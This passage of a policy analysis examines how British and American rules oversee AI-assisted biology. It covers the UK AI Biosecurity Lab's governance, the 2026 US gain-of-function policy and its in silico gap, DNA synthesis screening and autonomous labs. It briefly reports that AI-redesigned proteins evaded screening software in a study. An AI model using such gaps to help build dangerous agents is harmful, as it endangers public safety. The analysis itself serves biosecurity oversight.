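A scientific advisory committee with members from universities, industry and charities will support the lab. The government has promised details later, but has not said whether employees of OpenAI or Anthropic could sit on the committee, or whether the lab's managers could ignore its advice. It also has not said who will appoint the board, which would normally have more power than an advisory committee.

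The lab's legal form will affect what the public can find out. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers government departments and companies that the public sector wholly owns, but not every non-profit that takes public money. If the lab falls outside the Act, journalists and researchers could still request the sponsoring department's papers, but they would have no right to the lab's own records.

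### Which British rules would cover its experiments

British law already covers most physical work with dangerous organisms, whoever pays for it. The main rules are as follows:

- **Genetic modification.** Under the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014, a laboratory that alters a microbe's genes must assess the risk to people and the environment and take advice from a safety committee. It then places the work in one of four classes. Work in the top two classes cannot start without the regulator's consent.
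- **Dangerous pathogens.** The Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002 require employers to match their precautions to the danger of the organism. Ebola virus, for example, is in the highest of four hazard groups. Some animal pathogens, such as foot-and-mouth virus, also require a licence.
- **Security.** Under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, a laboratory must notify the Home Office before it holds certain listed pathogens or toxins. The police can ask who has access to them, and the home secretary can bar a particular person.
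- **Weapons.** The Biological Weapons Act 1974 makes it a crime to develop or produce a biological agent of a type and in a quantity that has no peaceful justification.

If the lab does its experiments at one of the national biosecurity centres, that centre may already hold the necessary permissions. If the lab opens its own high-containment site, it will have to obtain them, which could take much longer than setting up access to a model. A new site would also add to the risk of accidental release, which the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* warns will grow as such laboratories multiply, particularly if staff do not follow proper procedures.

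These rules start to apply at different points in a project. If a scientist asks a model which changes to a flu virus's surface protein might make a better vaccine, the regulations on genetic modification apply only once someone builds the altered virus, not to the model's list of answers. Even then, the required assessment covers harm from the organism itself, such as a worker becoming infected, but not the risk that a stranger could use the published results to make something more dangerous.

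The Medical Research Council and the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, two public funders, share a policy on dual-use research with the charity Wellcome. They ask applicants to consider how others might misuse the work, and they expect reviewers to do the same. But the policy covers only research they fund. The government has announced the lab's £100 million as direct support, without saying whether similar conditions will apply. Unless it adds them, the lab could receive the money without being asked the dual-use questions that a university team might face for a modest grant.

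In a *Nature* article summarised by Homeland Security News Wire, the virologists Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey proposed that dual-use policies should take account of AI. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had earlier suggested voluntary guidelines for developers of biological AI tools because it thought the risks were still too poorly understood to regulate. The lab could adopt such guidelines for its own models without waiting for Parliament, and ministers could make them a condition of its funding.

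### How it compares with the American arrangement

The British lab will be further from government than an American national laboratory, which works on a federal site towards objectives that DOE sets. According to Reid, Britain is now deliberately forming AI institutions outside its existing departments. The Cabinet Office says it wants the lab to recruit leading technical talent and move as fast as a company. Recruitment was also a large part of why the United States used contractors.

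Being separate from government does not by itself make the lab independent of the companies. The British government has published no equivalent of the duty of objectivity that binds nearly all of DOE's laboratories. It could impose one in the lab's founding documents or funding agreement, which would be easier before the lab starts to depend on the companies' models.

Both countries accept in-kind contributions from companies, the United States through the Genesis Mission Consortium. But DOE also pays companies to take part in research projects, whereas the British government has announced only contributions from companies. Control of the models may also differ, because credits usually buy time on a model that the company hosts, whereas OpenAI installed models at Los Alamos. The questions that a biodefence lab sends to a company could be sensitive, because they might reveal which threats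 worry the government.

Britain and DOE differ most in the terms they have published. DOE has posted sample contracts, while Britain has issued only press releases. The public does not know who would own a model trained on British pathogen data, whether the companies may train their models on the lab's questions, or who would test a model for misuse before the lab shared it.

Some of this gap is reasonable, because DOE had thousands of applicants who needed to know what they might have to sign, and the British lab is much newer. The American terms are also only templates, and OpenAI's agreement for its models at Los Alamos is not public either. Britain could still publish its agreements once the parties sign them, with any sensitive parts removed.

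### Should the companies help pay for the defence?

Two of the companies whose models add to the biological risk, according to the government, will supply up to two-thirds of the lab's resources. A critic could object that this lets them present themselves as part of the solution while they continue to add to the problem. The Treasury called their contribution a "vote of confidence" in Britain, a generous description given that their products are part of the reason for the lab. The lab might also hesitate to publish a finding that embarrassed a company if it hoped that company would renew its credits.

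The two sides already have close ties. Reid reports that Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the prime minister's AI adviser. This makes written rules on conflicts of interest more useful, though it is not evidence of improper influence.

The credits give the companies no formal control. The announcement offers them no board seat or veto over research, and public funding will be the lab's main source of cash for salaries. With four company partners, the lab could lose one and carry on, though losing OpenAI or Anthropic would harm its work. OpenAI's argument that defenders need equally powerful tools applies here. If the lab refused the models, attackers could still use whatever models they could get, and the lab would have to work with weaker tools.

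The argument about tools is a persuasive reason for the lab to use the models, but not for it to take them as gifts. The government could buy access at the normal price, as it buys other equipment, and keep the companies at arm's length, though that would cost much more public money. The government could instead make AI companies pay a cash levy, which the lab could spend on whatever it needed, including a competitor's model. A levy would follow the usual principle that a polluter pays for the damage, whereas here the companies decided how much to offer and are contributing their own product.

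The risk that a company will influence the lab depends heavily on whether it can withdraw its credits when it dislikes the lab's findings. An agreement that fixed the amount and period of the credits in advance, and let the lab publish without the company's approval, would address much of this concern. The government has not said whether its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic include either term.

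## What biosecurity review must the biology pass?

The American rules for risky biology are more detailed than anything Britain has announced for its new lab, but parts of them may not be working yet. The U.S. government's policy of 20 July 2026 bans federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research and sends borderline projects to a single national review body. A biologist at Los Alamos or Livermore must also satisfy older rules on listed pathogens, the laboratory's biosafety committee and possibly a separate DOE policy. Help from an AI model makes almost no difference to which of these reviews the work must pass.

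### How the rules came about

American oversight of dual-use biology grew out of alarm over two research groups that, in 2011, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. Officials and scientists argued over whether journals should print the methods. In 2012 the government told its funding agencies to review their projects for dual-use research of concern, meaning work whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. That policy covered 15 pathogens and toxins. A companion policy in 2014 required universities and laboratories to set up committees to do part of the review.

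White House guidance in 2017 recommended that departments review experiments that might create a pathogen able to start a pandemic before funding them. In 2024 the Biden administration merged this guidance with other policies into a single policy with a longer list of agents. COGR, an association of research universities, produced a self-assessment form for the new policy. Researchers had to state, for example, whether they would revive an extinct pandemic pathogen and whether others could misapply their results. Depending on their answers, the project went to the institution's dual-use coordinator.

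The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, but the replacement took more than 14 months.

Meanwhile, the order stopped much of the work. Under NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued on 18 June, the agency would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign organisations in countries of concern or with weak oversight, and suspend support for other dangerous gain-of-function research. According to the University of Maine's summary, this included collaborations that received no NIH money.

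The 2026 policy replaced all four earlier documents. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* lists independent federal review and a funding ban among the options open to Congress. The White House adopted a version of each without new legislation, so a later president could undo them without Congress too. It also conceded in a footnote that stopping dangerous gain-of-function research nationwide, including privately funded work, would require a statute.

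### What counts as dangerous

An experiment is dangerous gain-of-function research if it seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving one, and could also seriously harm society. The outcomes are:

1. making a biological agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules;
2. weakening a helpful immune response to the agent, or a vaccine against it;
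3. making the agent resist useful drugs or other treatments, or helping it escape detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or reviving an eradicated or extinct agent.

The list comes from the 2025 order, and NIH's *Implementation Update* of May 2025 already ended with the item on extinct agents. But the 2026 policy applies the list to a wide range of organisms. The definition of a biological agent includes microbes that harm crops or damage food, water or materials, as well as those that infect people. DOE scientists who engineer microbes to break down tough plant matter for fuel therefore have to consider the definition, although few of those microbes could do harm on the scale it requires.

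The harm might be a surge in hospital admissions that overwhelms the health system, or the loss of trade in an important farm product. It can also be an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. A project could therefore qualify because of what other people would learn from its published results, even if the organism never left the laboratory.

Potential dangerous gain-of-function research is work that could lead to one of the outcomes, and agencies may fund it after review. Experts in the field must think the outcome has a "non-trivial likelihood", so a remote theoretical possibility does not count. Work that poses a substantial risk of such an outcome is banned, but the government has not set a number for either threshold. If experts gave a modified virus a 10 per cent chance of infecting a new species, they could reasonably disagree about whether the work needed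 review or was banned.

The policy does not prohibit medical countermeasures. In a footnote to the definition, the government says reviewers should weigh a project's contribution to countermeasures against its possible harm. The footnote's placement there suggests that a large enough benefit could keep a project out of the banned category.

### One proposal from start to finish

Suppose a team at Livermore wants to design an antibody drug that a virus cannot easily evade. An AI model has ranked the mutations most likely to let the virus escape the existing drug, and the team wants to build and test the top ten variants. Making a virus resist a treatment is one of the seven outcomes, so the team has to consider the policy even though the work is defensive. The policy applies to the plan to build the variants but not to the model's ranking, because purely computational work is exempt unless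 it involves a country or organisation of concern.

The lead scientist, or principal investigator, makes the first decision. Before applying for federal money, every principal investigator in the life sciences must attest in writing whether the work is or might be dangerous gain-of-function research. The Livermore scientist attests that the work might be.

The proposal then goes to the institutional review entity, a laboratory committee of at least five members with expertise in the life sciences. The government encourages institutions to include local residents and members of the biosafety committee. Members may not have a conflict of interest with the research, though the policy does not mention ties to the company that supplied an AI model. The committee and the scientist together write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. A separate official, the institutional contact, certifies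 under penalty of law that the application is accurate.

The funding agency reads the attestations and looks for risky projects that scientists failed to identify. If it is considering funding the Livermore proposal, it asks the scientist and the committee for a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan, then passes both to the independent review body.

The review body should finish within 90 days of receiving the documents, where practicable. Its members must cover 13 named areas, including microbiology, cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement. AI is not one of them, though the body can add other areas. Intelligence and defence agencies may contribute information. The body makes a recommendation, and the funding agency decides. The government has not said what happens if an agency wants to fund a project against the body's advice.

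The risk mitigation plan has to change the experiment so that it does not become dangerous gain-of-function research. The Livermore team could put the mutated surface protein on a harmless particle that cannot reproduce, which would still show whether the antibody binds to the protein. The team could also restrict who sees the sequences, tighten its cybersecurity and warn journals before submitting a paper.

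The policy's definitions say a plan cannot be used to allow even *potential* dangerous gain-of-function research, yet elsewhere the policy lets agencies fund such research after review. It is therefore unclear whether the team must redesign the experiment until experts no longer expect any of the seven outcomes, or may go ahead with some remaining risk. Agencies need to settle this in their guidance, because the stricter reading would rule out some live-virus experiments that countermeasure developers want to do.

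A department head can request an expedited review, which should take no more than 30 days, for research that responds directly to a declared health or farming emergency or is critical to national security. Biodefence projects at a weapons laboratory could often qualify on security grounds. The department head must consult the president's science and national security advisers, and the research's potential benefits must be judged greater than its risks before the review begins.

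If the project is funded, the committee checks at least once a year that the team is following the plan, and the funding agency must approve any changes. If the risk increases, the team should stop and notify the committee, the institutional contact and the agency. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop immediately and notify all three within 24 hours.

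This duty fills part of a gap in DOE's sample agreements, which let a laboratory stop a company's activities only when the company has broken a rule. If an experiment on the variants produced alarming results and the team carried on, the team would now be breaking a rule.

A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report dangerous gain-of-function research can lose current funding and, for up to five years, eligibility for federal life sciences money. An honest mistake could therefore lead to the same penalties. The review body may audit up to 25 per cent of negative attestations each year, but the policy sets no minimum.

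For most projects, the review will probably end with the scientist's first written answer. Answering yes adds months of work before any money arrives, while answering no carries a chance of an audit. The penalties encourage honesty, but they work best against scientists who know their answer is false. Because the threshold is so vague, a scientist could sincerely decide that a risky project falls outside the definition. The review body must publish an annual report on its recommendations, which may show how other institutions interpret the threshold.

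### Contractors, companies and the terms they must sign

The policy covers the national laboratories, including those that contractors run. Its definition of a principal investigator includes researchers at "government-owned, contractor-operated laboratories", whether or not the government employs them. Without that wording, Los Alamos could have argued that its biologists, who work for the contractor Triad, were neither government scientists nor ordinary grant recipients.

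Los Alamos must also evaluate biology that the government does not fund, because it receives federal money for other biology. If OpenAI paid for an experiment there, the laboratory would have to check the work against the definitions and report any potential or actual dangerous gain-of-function research to its main life sciences funder each year. But the ban covers only federal funding, so the experiment could continue unless another rule stopped it. DOE might object that using a federal building counts as federal support, and its guidance could answer that question.

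A company that receives federal life sciences funding has the same duties as a university, because the policy counts companies that do life sciences research as research institutions. A company without such funding is only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent checks, but failing to do so could affect its eligibility for future funding and contracts.

By 16 January 2027, agencies should include three terms in every life sciences award:

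- The recipient accepts that compliance with the policy matters to the government's decision to pay.
- A researcher's violation may count as a violation by the employer.
- A breach of the oversight, tracking or reporting duties may bring immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility.

The requirement explicitly covers Other Transactions, which DOE uses for its Genesis Mission awards. If DOE signs a biology award without the terms, it will have to amend the award later to include them.

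The payment term exposes recipients to the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover three times its losses from someone who knowingly obtains money through a false statement that matters to payment. Whistleblowers can bring these cases and keep a share of the recovery. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, a law firm's summary, warns institutions about this risk. The term would not decide a case by itself, because the Supreme Court held in 2016 that calling a requirement a condition of payment is relevant but not conclusive. But it would make it harder for a company to argue that a false attestation did not matter to payment.

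Ineligibility applies only to federal life sciences funds, so it would hurt many universities more than a weapons laboratory, where biology is a small part of the budget. A laboratory might still lose its biologists to institutions that could apply for grants.

The award terms would not bind a company that only gives a laboratory free access to a model. Under the policy, an award is a provision of federal funds, so a memorandum of understanding does not count as one, and neither does the AI Bridge Agreement, which transfers no money. If the Livermore team used a donated model, only the laboratory would have the biosecurity duties.

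Federal money cannot support life sciences research in a country of concern, or research abroad by an institution or person of concern. For other foreign projects, the funding agency must ensure that the foreign institution meets American biosafety and biosecurity standards. A federally funded project between Livermore and Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab would need that check, which would be hard to complete until the British lab had written its own rules.

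### Does free access to a model count as support?

The proposal must name its key personnel, meaning anyone who makes a substantive, measurable contribution to the science, whether or not they are paid. This could include a company engineer who helped design the Livermore experiment. Key personnel must disclose support for their research from all non-federal sources, including "material and in-kind support". In-kind support means goods or services instead of cash.

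Free access to a commercial AI model seems to fit that description. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of changes in research rules, describes a similar NIH requirement to disclose all resources available for a researcher's work, whether or not they have monetary value. On that reading, a company could not avoid disclosure on the grounds that the account was free.

Whether scientists must disclose access to an AI model may depend on how they get it. OpenAI has promised GPT-Rosalind to selected national-laboratory biologists, who should probably disclose it because they would be receiving a company resource that many competing applicants lack. The models on the Venado supercomputer are a harder case because many laboratory scientists share them, much as they might share an expensive microscope. Listing them under each person's name would give a funding agency little information.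 But the policy also covers resources that reach a scientist "indirectly", and a strict official could apply that word to Venado. The disclosure clause does not mention AI models, so agencies would need to address them in guidance.

Disclosure would help an agency spot a conflict of interest, such as when a scientist with free access to a company's model is also evaluating it. It would not show the review body what the model could do or which restrictions the company had lifted for trusted users. Reviewers can request more information, but the policy does not require the risk assessment to describe the software a team uses.

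### The older rules on pathogens and biosafety

The 2026 policy leaves the Federal Select Agent Program in place. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the program, which controls several dozen pathogens and toxins, including Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. A laboratory must register before it possesses, uses or transfers one of them, and the FBI checks the people who will have access. Certain experiments, such as giving a listed pathogen resistance to a drug that doctors use against it, need specific permission in advance.

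These rules apply whoever funds the work, so they would cover an experiment paid for entirely by an AI company. They also cover genetic material that could be used to produce an infectious form of a listed virus, but not digital sequence data. If the Livermore team's virus is not listed, the programme does not review the experiment, however dangerous the variants might be. The 2026 policy was designed to cover such cases by basing review on likely consequences.

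Congress tightened access to select agents in the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002. DOE's *Conduct and Approval of Select Agent and Toxin Work* (2013) cites the same law as the reason for the department's own research on these agents, because the law directed the energy secretary to expand work on detecting and identifying them. The weapons laboratories therefore have a legal mandate to study some of the most tightly controlled organisms.

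Institutional biosafety committees handle everyday safety. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* from ASPR, the health department's emergency preparedness office, these committees or biosafety professionals decide which of four biosafety levels a project needs. Level 1 is for microbes that do not normally make healthy people ill, and level 4 is for the most dangerous pathogens. DOE told its contractors in 2001 to set up such committees. At Berkeley Lab, another DOE laboratory, scientists submit a description of their work with biological materials to the biosafety office, and the committee or a biosafety officer reviews it.

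A biosafety committee mostly considers whether an organism could infect a worker or escape. The institutional review entity must also consider what other people could do with the results. The Livermore team's particles are harmless, so it might pass the biosafety review easily and still face hard questions about publishing a list of mutations that make a drug ineffective.

NIH plans to widen what the biosafety committees cover. Its current guidelines apply to research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material at institutions it supports, so they do not by themselves cover work on unaltered natural pathogens. In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed adding natural pathogens that cause human disease, as well as toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that cause disease). A senior official at each institution would have to give NIH a written assurance of compliance, valid for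 four years. Institutions would also have to report every incident at biosafety levels 3 and 4. NIH stopped taking comments on 19 October and had not finalised the draft by mid-November, according to Harvard Medical School.

DOE's current policy on select agents, P 434.1B, also sets expectations for how laboratories at its sites that handle these agents open and operate (DOE, 2016). The 2013 version, P 434.1A, banned all biosafety level 4 work on DOE sites and required DOE's approval for any new level 3 laboratory meant for select agents. It also barred select agent work, even on classified projects, unless the head of the local DOE office knew the details. DOE may have changed these terms in 2016, when it extended the policy to agents that the agriculture department regulates.

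It is unclear whether P 434.1B is still in force. DOE's directives record lists it as current but shows no update since November 2016. On 13 August 2026 the department released an overhaul of its operating rules that revised or cancelled about 58 directives, according to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026). Neither Berkeley Lab nor DOE's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), in which the department promises to maintain "rigorous safety and security standards", lists the affected directives.

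If DOE cancelled the policy, much of the protection would remain. The select agent rules do not depend on it, and DOE's worker safety regulation separately covers biological safety, which the department cannot change by rewriting a directive. The policy also lacks a contractor requirements document, the attachment DOE normally uses to bind a laboratory's contractor to a directive. But if the 2013 terms survived into the 2016 version, cancelling it would remove DOE's ban on biosafety level 4 work at its own sites and the guarantee that a local federal official knows about classified projects.

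### Have the agencies met their deadlines?

The policy's deadlines run from 20 July 2026:

- **18 October 2026:** Funding agencies set up the independent review body.
- **17 November 2026:** Funding agencies issue guidance, and the director of national intelligence and the secretaries of state, agriculture and health list the foreign entities of concern.
- **16 January 2027:** Institutions have a review entity, an institutional contact and annual training in place, and agencies have the new terms in their awards.

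It is unclear whether the government met the October and November deadlines. Harvard Medical School still described agency guidance as something to watch for, but its newest entry is from 16 November, the day before the guidance was due. Officials need only publish the list of foreign entities "as appropriate", so it could exist without being fully public.

The policy also sets conflicting deadlines for the guidance, 180 days in its opening section and 120 days in its section on implementation. NIH's notice to researchers, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), uses 120 days. An agency that chose the longer period could publish its guidance on 16 January, the day laboratories had to have their committees and procedures ready.

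DOE's guidance matters most for the national laboratories. DOE presented its August overhaul as a way to simplify day-to-day operations and did not mention gain-of-function research in the announcement. Los Alamos and Livermore need DOE to explain how the policy applies to an operating contract that covers far more than biology, and whether donated AI models count as support. They can set up committees without those answers, but the committees may then apply different standards to similar experiments.

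The 2025 suspension continues until the review body exists and agencies have issued their guidance. NIH said in July that projects it had already flagged as potential dangerous gain-of-function research would stay paused until its own requirements were ready. If the Livermore team sought federal money during the suspension, it would have to wait even if its plan was good, which would delay any improved antibody. Scientists who decide that their work falls outside the definition can continue, but they must keep checking that it still does.

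## Does the review reach work done by AI alone?

The review mostly does not reach work done by AI alone. Under the 2026 high-risk research policy, a scientist may use federal money to design a new microbe on a computer, and the review starts only when somebody proposes to make it. Starting the review at that point is defensible while designs are hard to turn into organisms, but it becomes harder to defend as robots do more of the making. This approach also works only if the policy covers whoever makes the microbe.

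### The in silico clause

One paragraph of the U.S. government's policy covers in silico research, meaning research done entirely by computer. If a proposal includes a plan to create or modify a biological agent, and the work could count as dangerous gain-of-function research, the policy applies even if the idea came from a model. Without such a plan, scientists may build models and software and use them to design "novel forms of biological agents", unless the work involves an entity of concern.

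The government says that work done by AI alone "is not prohibited", but the policy still partly applies to it. A computational biologist who applies for federal money has to sign the attestation, because the policy's definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics. However, dangerous gain-of-function research has to be done "with a biological agent", and a file of genetic sequences is not an agent. She can therefore truthfully answer that she is not doing such research, and her project is not reviewed.

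The exception for entities of concern does not depend on how dangerous the work is. A federal agency could not pay a laboratory in China to model an enzyme from baker's yeast, but it could pay a team in California to design a flu virus that infects more species, as long as nobody proposed to build it.

The Biden administration's 2024 policy had roughly the same scope. It required review only of physical work but encouraged institutions to oversee computer models that could directly enable someone to design a dangerous new agent. The 2026 policy drops that recommendation and promises a government group to monitor the field. This moves oversight from the institutions doing the work to federal officials, who may never hear of a particular project.

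There are decent reasons to leave computational work out of the review. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that someone has to synthesise and test an AI-generated design before anyone knows whether it works or is dangerous. Reviewing every computational project would also overload the committees with ordinary bioinformatics.

Still, some AI designs do work. The Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a study from Stanford and the Arc Institute, published in *Science* in August 2026, in which AI designed the genomes of 16 functional viruses. The viruses infect bacteria and might lead to new treatments. Under the new policy, a federally funded team could design such viruses freely but would have to consider the definitions before building them. Read literally, the definition of a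 biological agent includes viruses that kill bacteria, because bacteria are living organisms. But these viruses are very unlikely to cause serious harm to society, so the team could honestly attest that the work was not dangerous gain-of-function research.

A worse problem arises when the designer and the maker are different people. If a federally funded laboratory publishes a worrying design and a company outside the policy builds it, neither step gets a federal review. The government does tell institutions to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security or the safety of life sciences research, which could cover such a design. But each institution decides for itself whether a publication would do that.

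### The group that is supposed to watch

The policy gives the interagency group that the White House science office promised the task of monitoring, but no power to examine or stop a project. Nextgov overstated the group's role when it described it as a new oversight body that would review how scientists use and develop AI in biology. The policy also sets no date for the group's first meeting and does not require it to publish anything, whereas the independent review body must name its members and report every year.

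It is unclear whether the group has met. The Congressional Research Service updated its account of the policy on 16 November, almost four months after the government issued it. The account explains the in silico clause but does not mention the group. This is only weak evidence that the group has not met, because officials from several agencies can meet without announcing it.

If the group does nothing, the fallback is the science office's review of the whole policy, which must consider new risks from emerging technology. The office must do this review at least once every four years, but four years is as long as ChatGPT has existed.

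### One enzyme, four cases

Following one harmless project through the rules is the easiest way to see what they cover. Suppose scientists have an enzyme that breaks down tough plant matter for fuel, and they want it to work at a higher temperature.

**A scientist asks a model to summarise papers.** A biologist at Los Alamos gives a chatbot forty published papers on the enzyme and asks for a summary. No biosecurity rule applies. If she later applies for federal money, her attestation will cover the experiments she proposes, regardless of what she read beforehand or how she read it. Information security rules do apply. Laboratory officials decide which AI tools staff may use and with which data, and the biologist decides the rest. Published papers are fine, but a colleague's unpublished sequences might not be.

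**The laboratory and a company train a model.** Los Alamos has measured how 5,000 variants of the enzyme perform at different temperatures. The laboratory and an AI company train a protein model on those measurements to predict which changes will improve the enzyme. This work is purely computational, so it is not subject to review under the in silico clause. If DOE funds it, the lead scientist attests that the work is not dangerous, and no committee reviews the model.

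Any review for misuse would have to come from the contract. Under DOE's sample Data Use Agreement, the partners would test a high-risk model before releasing it, but they would probably not consider a model of a fuel enzyme high-risk. The laboratory and the company would therefore decide whether the work needs review. The same would be true if the measurements came from a virus's surface protein, although the sample terms should then require a safety assessment before release.

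The model proposes six changes to the enzyme's gene, and the laboratory puts the altered gene into a soil bacterium. Several rules now apply. A bacterium that rots plants may count as a biological agent under the 2026 policy, and heat tolerance resembles greater stability, one of the seven listed outcomes. But no sensible expert would expect the experiment to seriously harm society. The lead scientist attests that the work falls outside the definition, and that settles the matter unless the funding agency disagrees or the review body audits the attestation.

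The laboratory's biosafety committee also has a say, because the bacterium contains engineered genes. It would keep that role under the replacement rules NIH proposed in August if the bacterium posed any known or potential risk to human health. NIH says it wants to cover all biohazards while cutting red tape for low-risk research, which should suit a project like this one. But according to NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026), the new rules would apply to biomedical research "in laboratory settings", so the committee would still have no duty to review the design stage.

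Suppose a company with no federal life sciences money uses its own model to design the same bacterium and makes it in its own laboratory. It does not have to submit an attestation or have a review committee, although skipping equivalent checks could count against it if it later wanted federal money or contracts. An AI developer that sells software to the government might take that risk seriously, but a small biotechnology firm that does not plan to seek federal money or contracts could ignore it.

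NIH's rules do not apply to the company either, though a few places, such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, have local laws on genetic engineering. Ordinary workplace safety law applies, and deliberately making a biological weapon is a crime. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the Federal Select Agent Program is the only federal biosafety and biosecurity law with enforceable penalties. The soil bacterium is not on the program's list, so review is largely up to the company.

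That outcome is fine for a fuel enzyme, but the company would also make the decision if it were working with an unlisted pathogen. The White House has assigned another interagency group to explore measures for privately funded research.

### The check at the DNA supplier

Most laboratories that build a designed gene order the DNA from a supplier, so the government can also put a check there. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on screening these orders. Anyone who receives federal life sciences money must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. The supplier must verify the customer and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with approved software. It must also report flagged orders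 and keep its records for at least eight years.

The policy comes fully into force in October 2027. Los Alamos would then have to order its altered enzyme gene from a certified supplier, but the company working alone could buy from anyone. Some suppliers serve both kinds of customer and may screen all orders, though they don't have to. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that a firm that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

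This check suits AI-designed biology better than the scientist's attestation does, because it looks at the actual sequence. But software that compares orders with known dangerous sequences may miss a design that does the same job with a different sequence. The Hindustan Times recounts a 2025 study in which some proteins redesigned by AI got past the screening software in computer tests. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and the companies shipped fixes before the paper appeared. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will now set the standards and test the software, if Congress funds the work.

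The duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the developers of the models that produced the design. In June 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed an open letter, reported by Nextgov, that urged Congress to make DNA screening mandatory. This is a good idea, and it would also put the burden on an industry other than their own. Bills in both chambers of Congress would address the private market, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative thinks each needs improving and wants a combined version early in the next Congress.

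### DOE's own rule on generative AI

The U.S. Department of Energy's policy P 203.1, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes the department's AI users responsible for checking what a model produces, in proportion to the risk. They may enter only the kinds of data officials have approved for the tool they are using. Any use the policy calls high-impact needs approval from the department's chief AI officer. The policy does not mention biosecurity.

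DOE's website has conflicting copies of P 203.1, which differ on the Genesis Mission. The version that the energy secretary approved on 29 December 2025 exempted basic and applied research, "except where the purpose of such research is to develop particular GenAI applications", and gave the Genesis Mission as an example of research that was not exempt. The copy marked Change 1, dated 28 January 2026, omits that exception.

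The January text is the later of the two, so Genesis Mission research is exempt like any other research. DOE recorded the edit as an administrative change, a label it normally uses for minor corrections, though the edit removed the department's flagship AI programme from its AI policy. DOE may have changed the policy again in its August overhaul of directives.

Guidance from the White House budget office presumes that AI is high-impact when agencies use it to design or develop hazardous biological agents. Without the research exemption, a federal team building such a tool for the Genesis Mission might have needed the chief AI officer's approval before deploying it. The officer is not a biosecurity expert, but the approval would at least have come from someone outside the project.

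The edit changed less for the laboratories than it seems to. The policy leaves contractors' use of AI to existing information security rules, and contractors account for nearly all use at Los Alamos and Livermore. P 203.1 also lacks the attachment that the U.S. Department of Energy's *Departmental Directives Program* (2024) requires for contractors' duties. It does tell laboratories to make sure that contractors respect the markings on sensitive data. But a Los Alamos biologist who asked a model to design a protein was probably already outside most of the policy in December.

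### When a model runs the experiments

The in silico clause assumes that designing comes first and making comes later, with a human decision in between. In an automated laboratory, designing and making alternate, sometimes with very little human decision-making between them.

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that builds automated laboratories, tried this in an experiment they reported in early 2026. They wanted a cheaper recipe for making proteins without living cells, using the machinery from broken-open bacteria mixed with other ingredients. GPT-5 proposed recipes, Ginkgo's robots mixed and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to propose the next batch. Over six rounds, they tested more than 36,000 recipes and cut the ingredient cost of a standard test protein by about 40 per cent, from $698 to $422 per gram.

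People still had to keep the laboratory running, and the result concerned one protein and one production method, so it does not show that a model can run biology experiments in general. Before the robots mixed a batch, software checked that they could physically carry out the recipes, but it did not check whether the recipes were safe. That gap hardly mattered here, because the mixture contained no living organism and the test protein, which glows, is harmless.

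The 2026 policy would hardly apply to this experiment, since nobody created or modified a biological agent. DNA screening would not have helped either, because the model changed the ingredients, not the gene. Each round averaged about 6,000 recipes, more than any scientist could read and consider against seven outcomes.

If the robots had been modifying microbes instead, a federally funded scientist would have attested before the project began, when the model had not yet proposed anything. The scientist's continuing duty to halt risky work would still apply, but it helps only if somebody notices the risk. The annual committee check would be too slow, and it covers only projects that have already gone through the national review.

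DOE is building laboratories where this question could come up. Its Orchestrated Platform for Autonomous Laboratories, or OPAL, brings together Berkeley, Argonne, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest national laboratories. DOE plans for AI and robots to design and run biological experiments across the four sites, mostly on microbes and plants useful for energy and materials. Very little of that work should come near the definition of dangerous research. But a model at one laboratory might design a change that robots at another carry out. The policy requires each institution to evaluate the research done there, so both would need to know what the model had proposed.

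A workable approach would be to review an automated project's limits instead of its individual designs. Before the project started, the committee could approve a list of organisms, genes and types of change, and the control software could hold anything outside the list until a person had looked at it. The screening policy already has a similar rule for benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. They will have to refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. Agencies could ask for the same kind of hold on other equipment in their guidance on the 2026 policy, without changing the policy itself.

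### Controlling the training data

A different proposal would apply before there is any design to review. In February 2026 more than 100 researchers backed a plan in *Science* to restrict access to some of the data used to train biological AI models. It sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, a name that echoes laboratory biosafety levels. Nearly all biological data would sit at the lowest level and stay open. Controls at the higher levels would range from registering for an account to working inside a secure computing environment, and would be stricter for data more useful for designing dangerous viruses.

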